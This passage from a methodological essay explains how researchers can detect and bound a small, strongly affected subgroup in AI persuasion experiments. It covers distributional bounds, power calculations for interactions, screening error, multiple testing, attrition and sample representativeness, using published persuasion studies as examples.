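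Ding and colleagues applied their test to Head Start, a US preschool programme, and found that its effects varied significantly, even after they allowed for the children's age, initial academic skills and whether they were learning two languages. Persuasion experiments can use the same approach to test whether effects vary beyond what people's initial attitudes explain. This is more useful than testing for any variation at all, because on a 0–100 scale nobody who starts at 95 can move up 9.4 points. The hypothesis of a constant effect is therefore false before the experiment begins, and a test with a large enough sample will reject it.

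The test result also depends on the scale used to measure the outcome. Ding and colleagues prove that if one experimental group's scores are higher than the other's throughout the distribution, the scale can be stretched so that the difference between the groups is constant. A significant result also doesn't identify who responded differently, or show whether a few people differed a lot or many differed slightly.

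Replicating an average effect is no substitute for a test like this. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, repeated 27 survey experiments on online volunteers and got results very close to those from nationally representative samples. They take this as a sign that effects vary little between people. The similar results are good evidence about traits that are more common in one kind of sample than the other. But, like the comparison of Democrats and Republicans in *Persuasion in Parallel*, they wouldn't reveal a few very persuadable people who were equally common in both groups.

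### What quantile effects show

Researchers can also compare the two groups at the same rank, such as median with median. The difference is called a *quantile effect*. In the table of four types, every quantile effect is 10 points, because 20 in one group is matched with 30 in the other, 40 with 50, and so on. The quantile effects would be the same even if the right-hand column were true, where a quarter of people rise 70 points and everyone else falls 10.

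Quantile effects describe how the distribution of scores changed. They equal individual effects only under *rank invariance*, the assumption that the AI doesn't change how people rank by score. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) uses this assumption to draw a full distribution of individual effects on borrowers. The assumption is hard to defend in persuasion, because a hidden group that moved 60 points would overtake most of the others.

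In the 2% example, the quantile effect on change scores is about 9 points at the median and 24 at the 99th percentile. The rise at the top is a warning sign, since a constant effect would give 9.4 at both. But the treatment moved everyone by either 8.4 or 60 points, and no one by 24. The 24 appears because ordinary fluctuation in scores mixed the two groups together.

Statisticians have since extended randomisation tests to individual effects. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021) covers quantiles of these effects and bounded null hypotheses, which set a limit on them, such as "nobody moved more than 20 points". Rejecting that hypothesis would be more direct evidence of a tail of large effects than a difference in spread would be.

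### Bounds on how many people moved

The minimum and maximum number of people an AI could have persuaded are easiest to work out when the outcome is yes or no. In the second study of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, a conversation with an AI raised the share of people signing a petition by 19.7 percentage points, so at least 19.7% of people signed because of the AI. If, hypothetically, 30% would have signed without the conversation, then 49.7% signed after it. The AI could have persuaded all of that 49.7%, but only in the unlikely case that it also put off everyone who would have signed without it.

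This is a simple use of the *Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds*, which limit how often two events can happen together when only their separate frequencies are known. For any scores $a$ and $b$,

$$\max\{F_1(a) + F_0(b) - 1,\; 0\} \;\le\; P(Y(1) \le a,\, Y(0) \le b) \;\le\; \min\{F_1(a),\, F_0(b)\}$$

The *Makarov bounds* do the same for the size of the effect. Kolmogorov posed the underlying problem about sums of two random quantities, Makarov solved it, and Fan and Park brought the result into the study of treatment effects in 2010, according to the history in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024). In the form that *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) uses, the share of people whose effect is at most $\delta$ satisfies

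$$\max\Big\{\sup_y\,[F_1(y) - F_0(y-\delta)],\, 0\Big\} \;\le\; P(\tau_i \le \delta) \;\le\; 1 + \min\Big\{\inf_y\,[F_1(y) - F_0(y-\delta)],\, 0\Big\}$$

Suppose 3% of treated people rise by more than 80 points, while 1% of controls rise by more than 30. Then at least 2% of people would rise by more than 80 points with the AI and by 30 or less without it, so the AI's effect on them would be more than 50 points.

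The bounds tend to be wide. Heckman, Smith and Clements (1997), in *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments*, concluded that classical inequalities of this kind are not very informative about who gains from a programme. In the pawnshop study, the bounds put the share of borrowers who benefited between 28% and 96%. For the hidden 2%, they put the share of people who moved more than 30 points between 0.1% and 51%.

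The bounds are wide mostly because scores in the control group fluctuate. If the same population had control change scores with a standard deviation of 5 instead of 16, the bounds would narrow to between 2% and 5%, which would prove that the tail exists. Reducing the standard deviation that much by averaging would take about ten times as many independent measurements. Ten more questions in one sitting wouldn't be independent measurements if a person's mood shifts all the answers together. Using an outcome that hardly varies without persuasion is more promising.

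The bounds hold for one threshold at a time, and *Sharp Bounds in the Latent Index Selection Model* (2020) notes that they don't describe which whole distributions are possible. Fan and Park's version also assumes a continuous outcome. *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) explains that their upper bound may be wrong when many people have the same value, such as an attitude change of exactly zero, so researchers should use the corrected version for such data.

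### Mistaking change scores for individual effects

Treated people's change scores can't show on their own how far the AI moved each person, even though some are very large, because they also include ordinary fluctuation with a standard deviation of 16 points. If the AI moved every person by exactly 9.4 points, about 28% of them would still finish lower than they started, and about 5 in 900 would appear to have moved more than 50 points.

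An anonymous, unreviewed re-analysis of the Levers data, posted online, makes this mistake. It calls the share of treated people whose scores fell a "backlash rate", which averages 18% to 23% depending on the subject area. The average effect in its data is 7.4 points. If persuasion had moved everyone by exactly that much, and scores also fluctuated normally with a standard deviation of 16 points, about 32% of scores would have fallen without any backlash. The re-analysis also treats the spread of change scores on an issue as a measure of how differently people respond to persuasion, although change scores vary in a control group too.

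To find backlash caused by the AI, researchers have to compare treated people with controls. If 6% of treated people and 2% of controls fall by more than 20 points, then the AI moved at least 4% of people away from the position it argued for.

The same re-analysis estimates a separate effect for each of 598 issues, some of them with as few as 3 people in the control group. These estimates have a standard deviation of 6.2 points across issues, which looks like a large difference between subjects. But consider the sampling error of one such estimate, with about 60 treated people and $n_0$ controls:

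$$\text{SE} = 16\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{60} + \tfrac{1}{n_0}}$$

The sampling error comes to 9.5 points with 3 controls and 6.9 with 6. Even if control scores fluctuated by only 10 points, it would be between 4.6 and 6.1. Sampling error of this size could produce most or all of the spread, even if every issue had the same true effect. The 20 highest and 20 lowest estimates all rest on 3 to 9 controls, and chance produces extreme estimates more often in small groups. The re-analysis also presents 50 issues (8.4%) as cases where the AI backfired. If every issue had a true effect of 7.4 points and the estimates scattered by 6.2 points through chance alone, about 11% of them would be negative.

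A subtler version of the error is to look for traits shared by the people whose scores changed most. People who know little about a subject may answer less consistently, and would then be overrepresented in this group whether or not an AI had tried to persuade them. Researchers can check whether the same traits are just as common among the people in the control group whose scores changed most.

### Donations, where a few people could carry the mean

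Donations seem to be a better outcome for finding a small group of strongly affected people. Someone who normally gives nothing but gives £500 stands out more than someone who moves from 40 to 90 on an attitude scale, and a handful of such donors could account for an entire average effect.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, ran a donation experiment of this kind. Participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI about a neutral topic. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. In the version published in June 2026, the persuasive AI raised donations by 17.2% of the bonus compared with the neutral chat (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 23.1), and the canvassers raised them by 6.4% of the bonus.

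The article's main text doesn't give the distribution of donations. It does report that the share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and that the average gift among those who gave was higher by 12.9% of the bonus. The second difference isn't the effect on a typical donor, because the AI persuaded more people to give, so the two groups of donors aren't comparable sets of people. Hackenburg and colleagues have released the data behind their results, so others could plot the full distribution.

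Such a plot couldn't show much of a tail, though, because of the £1 limit. Nobody could give more than £1 extra, so an average increase of 17p means that at least 17% of people gave more than they otherwise would have. Without a limit, one person in a thousand giving an extra £172 would have produced the same average. The experiment is good evidence that the AI influenced a fair number of people, but it can't show whether a few of them would have given away their savings without the limit. The same applies to the donations in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, which rose by 8p on average, or by 12p when the bonus was between £2 and £4.

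In September 2026, a median of 4.5 months after the conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a new £1 bonus and could no longer detect an effect. A few people could still have been giving more without noticeably raising the average.

### When a study finds no cases at all

Sometimes the worry is about a specific event rather than a large shift, for example that someone stops taking prescribed medicine after talking to an AI. A study of *n* people may find no such case. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

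$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*. With no cases among 1,000 people, the upper 95% limit is 0.3%, or 300,000 people among 100 million users. With no cases among 10,000 people, the limit falls to 30,000 users. Even if all 42,357 people in the Levers study had talked to the persuasive AI and none had been a case, the limit would be about 7,000 users. These are upper limits, so the true number might be zero.

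The rule has conditions that persuasion studies don't easily meet. The *n* must count separate people who were exposed to the AI, so controls and repeat conversations don't add to it. Researchers must define a case before they look at the data and be able to recognise one when it happens. That excludes "an individual effect above 50 points", because nobody can observe an individual effect. If researchers would detect only half of the real cases, perhaps because the rest happen weeks after the last question, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

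The participants must also be a random sample of the people the limit is supposed to cover. An online panel isn't a random sample of 100 million users. If the people most at risk rarely sign up for paid surveys, a study of any size could find no cases even though the rate among users is far above 3/*n*.

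## Setting the sample size for a named subgroup

If researchers can name a subgroup they suspect is easy to persuade, they can estimate how much larger the effect is in that subgroup than among everyone else, instead of comparing whole distributions. This is still much harder than estimating the average effect. An experiment easily big enough for the average may have little chance of detecting a difference when the subgroup makes up 5% or 1% of the sample.

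### How precise is the difference?

Suppose *N* people take part, half of them talk to the persuasive AI, and a share *p* of each half has the trait. Let σ be the standard deviation of attitude scores within each half, after adjusting for initial attitudes.

The subgroup has *pN*/2 people in each arm, so each of its two means has a variance of $\sigma^2/(pN/2)$. The subgroup effect is the difference between those means, and its variance is their sum, $4\sigma^2/(pN)$. The same steps give $4\sigma^2/((1-p)N)$ for everyone else. Because the two groups contain different people, the variances add again, and the standard error of the difference is

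$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{4\sigma^2}{pN} + \frac{4\sigma^2}{(1-p)N}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N\,p(1-p)}}$$

When *p* is small, the standard error depends almost entirely on *pN*, the number of people in the subgroup, so doubling the number of people without the trait barely reduces it.

A power calculation usually starts from an effect and finds the sample size, but *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) notes that it can also run the other way, from a sample size to the effect a study would be likely to find. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. An estimate must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the extra 0.84 ensures that 80% of estimates get that far. With σ = 16, the minimum detectable differences in points are:

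| People in the experiment | Subgroup is 50% of sample | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.7 | 13.0 | 28.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 9.0 |
| 77,000 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 3.2 |

If the average effect is 9.4 points, as in the Levers study, an experiment with 1,000 people could reliably detect a vulnerable 5% only if that group moved about 22 points while everyone else moved about 9.

The figure of 28.5 is rough because a subgroup that makes up 1% of a sample of 1,000 has only ten people. A random split could easily put seven of them in one arm and three in the other, and one erratic answer would change the result by several points. Researchers can at least avoid the uneven split by randomising separately within the subgroup.

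A σ of 16 is a slightly pessimistic assumption. In the third Levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 2,625 people who talked with GPT-4.5 with 926 who read a message it had written. Their standard error of 0.54 implies a σ of about 14, which would make every figure in the table an eighth smaller. But people in the subgroup may answer less consistently than others. If their σ were 24, the figures for a small subgroup would grow by almost half.

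Adjusting for initial attitudes can greatly reduce the sample size a study needs. If unadjusted attitudes had a standard deviation of 27 points, a study without the adjustment would need nearly three times as many people. *Adaptive sample splitting for randomization tests* (2025) also recommends regression adjustment because tests within small subgroups may otherwise lack power.

Researchers also have to guess *p*, the subgroup's share of the sample, before they recruit anyone. *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power* examines this problem for clinical trials. If researchers expect a subgroup to make up 5% of 10,000 participants but it makes up only 3%, the minimum detectable difference rises from 4.1 points to 5.3.

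### The rule of 16

Statisticians call a difference between subgroup effects an *interaction*. Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, offers a rule of thumb for when half the sample has the trait. The standard error of the interaction is then $4\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, twice the $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ for the average effect. Gelman supposes that the interaction is half the size of the average effect, so its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, matching the average effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

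With a standard deviation of 16 points, an experiment needs about 91 people for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 9.4 points. If half the population moved 11.75 points and the other half 7.05, the experiment would need about 1,450 people for the same chance of detecting the 4.7-point difference between the halves. With 91 people, the chance of detecting that difference would be about 10%.

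A trial can have high power to detect an average effect but low power to detect a difference in effect between subgroups. The trial behind *What is the effect of a decision aid in potentially vulnerable parents?* aimed to enrol 950 patients, for 99% power to detect a 16% difference in parents' knowledge. The researchers also tested whether the decision aid worked differently for vulnerable groups. Under Gelman's assumptions, a trial with 99% power for the average effect has only about 19% power for the interaction.

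The assumption that the interaction is half the average effect is only a default. Gelman returned to it in a second post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). If the effect is 30 in one half of the sample and 10 in the other, the interaction equals the average effect and needs 4 times the sample that the average effect does. If the effects are 40 and 0, the interaction is twice the average effect and needs no extra people. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* sorts interactions into 12 types and recommends a sample size for each. The types depend on whether the trait reverses, removes or weakens the effect, and on how large the effect is within each group.

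People who worry about a vulnerable minority usually have a large interaction in mind, which helps, but they also have a small group in mind, which doesn't. Let *r* be the interaction divided by the average effect. The sample needed, as a multiple of the sample needed for the average effect, is

$$\frac{1}{r^2\,p(1-p)}$$

With *r* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.5, this gives Gelman's figure of 16. The figure rises to 84 for a 5% subgroup and 404 for a 1% subgroup. In the example above, 404 corresponds to about 37,000 people.

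Clinical researchers use the same ratio. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* reports that a trial is generally large enough to detect an interaction when the interaction is twice the average effect. *Design considerations in a clinical trial of a cognitive behavioural intervention*, the plan for a back pain trial, relies on this rule but adds that the subgroups must be of equal size. Equal sizes are a fair assumption when comparing patients with moderately and very troublesome back pain. If the subgroup is only 5% of the sample, detecting an interaction of that size takes five times as many participants as it would with equal subgroups.

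Some guides seem to contradict the rule of 16 because they measure the size of an interaction differently. *Interaction analyses* (2019) says that an interaction half the size of the main effect needs 4 times the sample, and one a quarter of the size needs 16 times. If a regression codes both the treatment and the trait as −1 and 1, it divides the average effect by 2 and the interaction by 4. An interaction half the size of the average effect in points therefore appears as a quarter of its size in the regression output, and both rules give 16. Stating the assumed effects in points for each subgroup avoids the confusion.

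### Control groups, repeat participants and separate arms

The table of minimum detectable differences assumes equal arms. With $n_1$ people talking to the persuasive AI and $n_0$ controls, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}}$$

so the smaller arm limits the precision. The second Levers study had 27,605 participants but only 1,415 controls. For a subgroup comparison, this is worth about as much as 5,400 people in equal arms. The third had 1,052 controls out of 19,812, worth about 4,000. These small control groups suited Hackenburg and colleagues, who mostly wanted to compare models and strategies with one another, but only about ten controls in the third study would belong to a 1% subgroup.

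| Design | Subgroup is 50% of sample | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77,000 people in equal arms | 0.65 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| All three Levers studies, with their actual control groups | 1.1 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Third Levers study, all conversations | 2.8 | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| Third Levers study, standard Grok-3 only | 4.0 | 9.1 | 20.0 |

(The second row counts one conversation for each participant in each study, and σ is 16 throughout.)

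The last row is for researchers who look for a vulnerable subgroup separately in each treatment arm. Even in the largest dataset in the field, only 974 people talked with the standard version of Grok-3, so analyzing that arm alone amounts to running a small experiment. Pooling the arms restores most of the precision, but the result is then an average over the models.

Repeat participants increase the minimum detectable differences further, because a second conversation with the same person doesn't add another member of the subgroup. The 76,977 participants in the Levers study were 42,357 unique people. If repeat conversations added no information, the minimum detectable differences would be about a third larger. The actual increase is somewhere between zero and that amount.

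Participants repeated the task more often in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, where 4,055 people held 16,088 conversations in the three attitude studies, about four each. Its main model gives each participant a personal baseline, so it doesn't treat four answers from one person as answers from four people. Letting the size of the effect vary from person to person as well would be safer for subgroup comparisons, because otherwise a few people who are persuaded every time can make a subgroup difference look more certain than it is.

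### When the screening question gets people wrong

The calculations so far assume that researchers know who belongs to the subgroup, but in practice they ask a question or two and put some people in the wrong group.

Suppose 2% of people are truly vulnerable and would move 20 points more than everyone else. The screening question has a sensitivity of 60%, meaning that it flags 60% of the vulnerable, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it correctly leaves out 95% of the others. Among 10,000 people:

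| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Truly vulnerable (200) | 120 | 80 |
| Everyone else (9,800) | 490 | 9,310 |

Only 120 of the 610 flagged people, or 19.7%, are truly vulnerable. Among those not flagged, the share is 0.9%. If mistakes in the screening are unrelated to how far people move, the difference between the two groups is

$$20 \times (0.197 - 0.009) \approx 3.8 \text{ points}$$

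A researcher would see a difference of 3.8 points and might conclude that the trait hardly matters. Detecting that difference would take about 9,900 people, whereas detecting the true difference of 20 points would take about 1,000 with a question that identified the trait perfectly.

False positives account for most of the shrinkage in the apparent difference, because people without the trait are so numerous. If sensitivity rose to 100% and specificity stayed at 95%, the apparent difference would rise only to 5.8 points. If specificity rose to 99% and sensitivity stayed at 60%, it would rise to about 10.8 points. For a rare trait, then, a strict definition that misses many people who have it is often better than a loose one that includes many who don't.

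Noise in a continuous score also increases the sample size a study needs. If 40% of the variation in answers to a question about trust in AI is noise, the estimated relationship between trust and persuasion shrinks by 40%, and the study needs about two-thirds more people. A commenter on Gelman's 2023 post argues that 16 is too optimistic because measurements are unreliable and some participants don't comply with the treatment.

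### Choosing the traits and the cut-offs

Splitting a continuous trait into "high" and "low" discards information. If the effect rises steadily with a normally distributed trait, splitting at the median requires about 57% more people than using the full scores. With 1,000 people, the smallest detectable gap between the average members of the two halves is 5.7 points with a split and 4.5 with the full scores.

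Splitting participants into groups at a cut-off also gives researchers an extra way to find what they are looking for. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes an invented researcher who is disappointed with p = 0.14, tries a median split on the age of participants' fathers and gets p = 0.048. A cut-off is reasonable if the theory predicts a threshold, for example that only people with no one to talk to are at risk, but researchers should choose it before they see the results.

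*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* uses the full scores and reports that AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for those at the 75th. These estimates are easy to read, but they describe people fairly close to the middle. Extrapolating to the most trusting or least informed 1% assumes that the effect keeps changing at the same rate.

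It helps to measure traits in a separate survey some days before the conversation, because questions about loneliness, for example, may affect a chat that starts a minute later. Researchers can also use the earlier survey to count the people who have the trait, so they can invite more of them.

Such oversampling is the most effective remedy when a subgroup is rare. If half of a 1,000-person experiment comes from a group that makes up 1% of the population, the minimum detectable difference falls from 28.5 points to 5.7. Finding those 500 people means screening about 50,000, assuming the panel includes them in the usual proportion. Researchers then have to weight the results to recover the population's average effect. Oversampling doesn't make a poor screening question more accurate. With the question above, it would cut the required sample from 9,900 to about 2,300, but the flagged group would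 still move only 3.8 points further than the rest.

### Testing several traits at once

A questionnaire can easily include a dozen possible moderators. If none of 14 traits changes the effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 14 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.0036 to count as significant, which makes the minimum detectable differences about a third larger. For a subgroup that makes up 5% of a sample of 1,000 people, the minimum rises from 13.0 to 17.4 points.

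The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results, instead of the chance of making even one false finding. Researchers put the *m* p-values in order from smallest to largest and find the largest *k* for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

With 14 tests, researchers compare the smallest p-value with 0.0036, the second smallest with 0.0071, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. They find the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest p-value is at or below its threshold, then count the *k* smallest as significant. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* applies this to 14 traits specified in advance, and two remain significant: initial attitude and knowledge of the issue. These traits moderated AI's lead over human persuaders, which isn't the same as its effect compared with a neutral chat.

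It helps to calculate how many significant results chance would produce, as the same study shows. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader, and 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's at the one-sided 5% level. If all the persuaders had been exactly as good as the AI, about 16 would have passed that test by chance, so these three results alone don't show that any human was more persuasive than the AI.

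Testing fewer traits avoids much of the loss of statistical power that comes from correcting for multiple tests. *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews* provides a checklist for judging subgroup findings. Its criteria include whether researchers specified the analysis beforehand, preferably with the direction they expected, and kept the number of subgroups small. In an AI persuasion study, researchers might name low issue knowledge and high trust in AI as their two main moderators, predict larger effects for both, and label all other subgroup analyses exploratory.

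### Why significant differences tend to be too large

Suppose a subgroup making up 5% of 1,000 participants truly moves 5 points more than everyone else. The standard error of the estimated difference is 4.6 points, so an estimate in the expected direction is significant only if it exceeds 9.1 points. A study has about a 19% chance of producing one. Significant estimates average about 11.6 points, more than twice the true difference, because the threshold excludes every estimate close to 5.

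The exaggeration gets worse as power falls. In Gelman's simulation with 10% power, the significant estimates averaged more than three times the true interaction. *Interaction analyses* likewise cautions that published interactions from small samples are likely to be overestimates, though not necessarily false. A researcher who plans a replication around an overestimate will make the new study too small. If the true difference is 5 points and the published one is 11.6, the replication will have less than a fifth of the people it needs.

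Gelman is most critical of researchers who find no average effect and then search the interactions for something to report. One of his examples is a claim that the effect of men's arm size on their political attitudes depends on their parents' socioeconomic status. Researchers who find a disappointing average effect in an AI persuasion study could do the same with trust, age or loneliness. Gelman advises accepting that estimates of interactions will be very uncertain, rather than ignoring interactions or assuming they are zero.

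### Comparing two verdicts is not a test

A common mistake is to test each subgroup separately and compare which effects are significant. Suppose everyone in a 1,000-person study moves exactly 8 points. For the 950 people without the trait, the standard error is about 1 point, so the effect is highly significant. For the 50 people with the trait, the standard error is 4.5 points, so an estimate of 8 points isn't significant. The researcher might report that the AI persuaded people without the trait but not those with it, even though the two effects are identical.

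*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that AI's lead over humans was significant in 45 of 49 subgroup levels. This doesn't show that AI had no lead in the other four, or that its lead there was different from elsewhere. Showing a difference between subgroups requires testing it directly, with an interaction test. Medical researchers have been slow to adopt these tests. *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power* cites reviews in which the share of trials reporting a formal interaction test was 13% in 1985, 43% in 1997, 6% in 2000–2003 and 27% in 2005–2006.

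### Reporting how large a difference could remain

*Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that trials rarely have enough power to detect interactions, so a non-significant interaction test may give "a false sense of consistency". *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews* explains that a null result makes a difference of a given size unlikely if the study had high power to detect it, but rules out very little if the power was low. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance what size of difference would matter, and they should never calculate power from the difference they observed.

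A confidence interval shows this. Two hypothetical studies use the earlier screening question, which flags 6.1% of people. In both studies, flagged people move 1 point more than the rest.

| People in the experiment | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | −7.3 to 9.3 | −6.0 to 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | −1.6 to 3.6 | −1.2 to 3.2 |

Both studies could truthfully report "no significant interaction", but in the smaller one, flagged people might still move 9 points further than everyone else. That gap is about as large as the average effect in the Levers study.

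Researchers can use an *equivalence test* to support the claim that a difference is small. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, for example 5 points. They then run two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one against a difference of +5 or more and the other against a difference of −5 or less. If they can reject both, they conclude that the difference is smaller than 5 points in either direction. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. Of the two studies, only the larger passes. If the true difference were zero, a study would need about 6,100 people for an 80% chance of passing.

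Researchers need to justify the margin, because almost any study can pass if the margin is wide enough. When the only concern is that a subgroup is *more* persuadable, they can drop the lower test and report only the upper limit.

The upper limit of 3.6 points applies to the average difference between flagged and unflagged people, so a tenth of the flagged group could still move 36 points further than everyone else. Errors in the screening question also shrink the measured difference. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, each point of true difference appears as only 0.19 points, so a limit of 3.6 for flagged people corresponds to about 19 for the truly vulnerable. In the smaller study, the corresponding limit would be about 49.

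## Recruiting the people most likely to be affected

Researchers usually calculate sample sizes on the assumption that vulnerable people take part in a study at the same rate as everyone else. If they don't, even a very large study may include hardly any of them, and no analysis can recover the effects on people who didn't take part.

### Where people drop out

People appeared in the Levers results only if they joined Prolific, chose the study, passed its screening and finished. Modest differences at each stage multiply. Suppose members of a vulnerable group are half as likely as other people to join the panel, half as likely to choose a study about AI, half as likely to pass the screening and 80% as likely to finish. They would then appear in the results at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or a tenth, of the rate for other people.

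If the group makes up 2% of the population, it makes up about 0.2% of the sample. The 76,977 participations in the Levers study would then include about 154 from this group, about 17 in the control condition. Even if researchers could identify every member, the minimum detectable difference would be about 12 points.

Researchers can't observe who never joined the panel or who scrolled past the study. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited only UK adults who were fluent in English. People who read with difficulty, rarely use a computer or are acutely ill are unlikely to sign up for paid surveys. It's harder to guess whether lonely people are underrepresented, because someone who seldom leaves home may have more time for surveys than most people. The Levers questionnaire had no questions about loneliness, mental health or reading ability, so we can't tell from its data whether the sample was skewed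 on any of these.

Researchers could check whether a panel underrepresents lonely people by asking its members the loneliness question from a national health survey, word for word. If 6% of adults in the national survey and 3% of panel members said they were often lonely, lonely people would be joining the panel at about half the rate of other adults. But the national survey also misses people who don't answer surveys of any kind.

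The Levers writing screener asked participants what one thing they would change about the world, and why. A GPT-4 model marked each answer as coherent or not. Its instructions included an example of a pass, hoping to eradicate malaria, and an example of a fail, "i like to buy cars". A screener like this keeps out bots and people who aren't trying, and a chat with someone who types nonsense wouldn't measure persuasion. But the screener may also exclude people who write poorly or are confused or distressed.

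The screening came before random assignment, so it doesn't bias the comparison between the AI and control groups, but that comparison covers only people who passed. Researchers could measure how much the screening changes the sample by asking about loneliness, trust and knowledge before the screener and reporting how many people at each level fail it.

People who leave after assignment are a different problem, because the AI may have caused them to leave. The Levers study lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants at this stage, depending on the round of conversations. In the third study, the losses differed between conditions by more than chance would explain (P < 0.001):

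| Condition in the third Levers study | Left before the final attitude questions |
|---|---|
| Control | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 3.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 3.8% |
| Grok-3 | 4.5% |

Hackenburg and colleagues checked their results by filling in each missing final score with the person's initial attitude, and their main findings held. This is reassuring about the average effect, but the check assumes that no one who dropped out changed their attitude, so it can't show whether a small number of them were strongly affected.

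Even an attrition rate of 3% or 4% can matter, because the vulnerable tail may be only 1% or 2% of people. Attrition was 2.5 percentage points higher in the Grok-3 condition than in the control condition. If the extra dropouts were people whom the conversation had upset or shaken, a vulnerable group could be missing from the results. They could just as easily be people who got tired of waiting for a slow reply. If the software saved unfinished conversations, they would help distinguish between these explanations.

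*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a *Nature* paper, studied AI conversations about elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the US presidential experiment, 2,457 people answered the initial questions and 2,306 finished, a loss of 6.1%. In the published review file, a referee asked about this loss because people willing to continue might also be more open to AI. David Rand, the corresponding author, and his colleagues replied that they had found no sign that dropout differed between people whose AI argued for Kamala Harris and people whose AI argued for Donald Trump. But both groups talked with a persuasive AI, so this comparison wouldn't show whether the same kind of person left both at the same rate.

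### What weighting can repair

Researchers often weight a sample to match the population. If people over 65 are half as common in the sample as in the census, each of them counts double. Hackenburg and colleagues did this for age, sex and education, using the UK's 2021 census, and got essentially the same results as without weights.

Weighting corrects the size of each census group but not who is in it. The weighted estimate is

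$$\hat\tau_w = \sum_g P(g)\,E[\tau_i \mid g,\ \text{in sample}]$$

where $P(g)$ is the population share of group *g*, such as women over 65 without a degree. The estimate equals the population's average effect if, in every group, the people in the sample respond on average like those who aren't in it.

Suppose 10% of women in that group are isolated and would move 30 points, while the rest would move 5. The true average for the group is 7.5. If only 1% of the women in the sample are isolated, the sample average is 5.25. Giving every woman a weight of four leaves it at 5.25, because isolated and well-connected women get the same weight. Researchers could weight by isolation if they had measured it and knew how common it was in the population. But if the sample included only a handful of isolated women, the result would depend heavily on their answers.

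The Levers check shows that the results don't depend much on the sample's mix of ages, sexes and education levels. Losing most of a small group also barely changes an average, because the group contributes so little to it. So Hackenburg and colleagues have good grounds for saying that their unrepresentative sample doesn't strongly limit their main conclusions, which are about averages. But the same loss would remove most of the evidence for a conclusion about the most strongly affected people.

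### Do online samples stand in for everyone?

Hackenburg and colleagues also defend their sample by citing Coppock's *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* (2019) and *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments* by Mullinix and colleagues (2015) as evidence that effects among paid online workers correlate strongly with effects in nationally representative samples. They argue that even if the absolute sizes of effects don't carry over, the relative sizes probably do, so a strategy that works best on Prolific should also work best elsewhere.

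That supports the Levers findings about which models and strategies persuade most. It is much less useful for understanding vulnerable people, for two reasons. First, average effects can match even when a small group in one of the samples responds very differently. Second, both samples consist of people who answer surveys, so even perfect agreement between them gives no information about people who are too ill or read too poorly to take part. The 27 repeated experiments in Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) have the same limit.

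Replicating a study in other countries doesn't remove this sampling problem either. In another comment on the *Nature* study, a referee raised differences in digital literacy and political interest between panel members and the wider population. Rand and colleagues responded with figures on their participants' political interest, education and conservatism, and with new experiments in Canada and Poland, where the effects were two to three times as large as in the US presidential race. These experiments are good evidence that AI can persuade voters outside the US too, but a Polish panel may well miss the same kinds of people as an American one.

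### Conversations that nobody chose

Experiments assign people to conversations that many of them would never have started. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), participants from Prolific had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds, and the survey automatically advanced those in a chatbot conversation after 500 seconds. Many Levers participants went well past the two turns required for their fixed fee, so they evidently didn't mind continuing, but they had already agreed to spend time on a survey.

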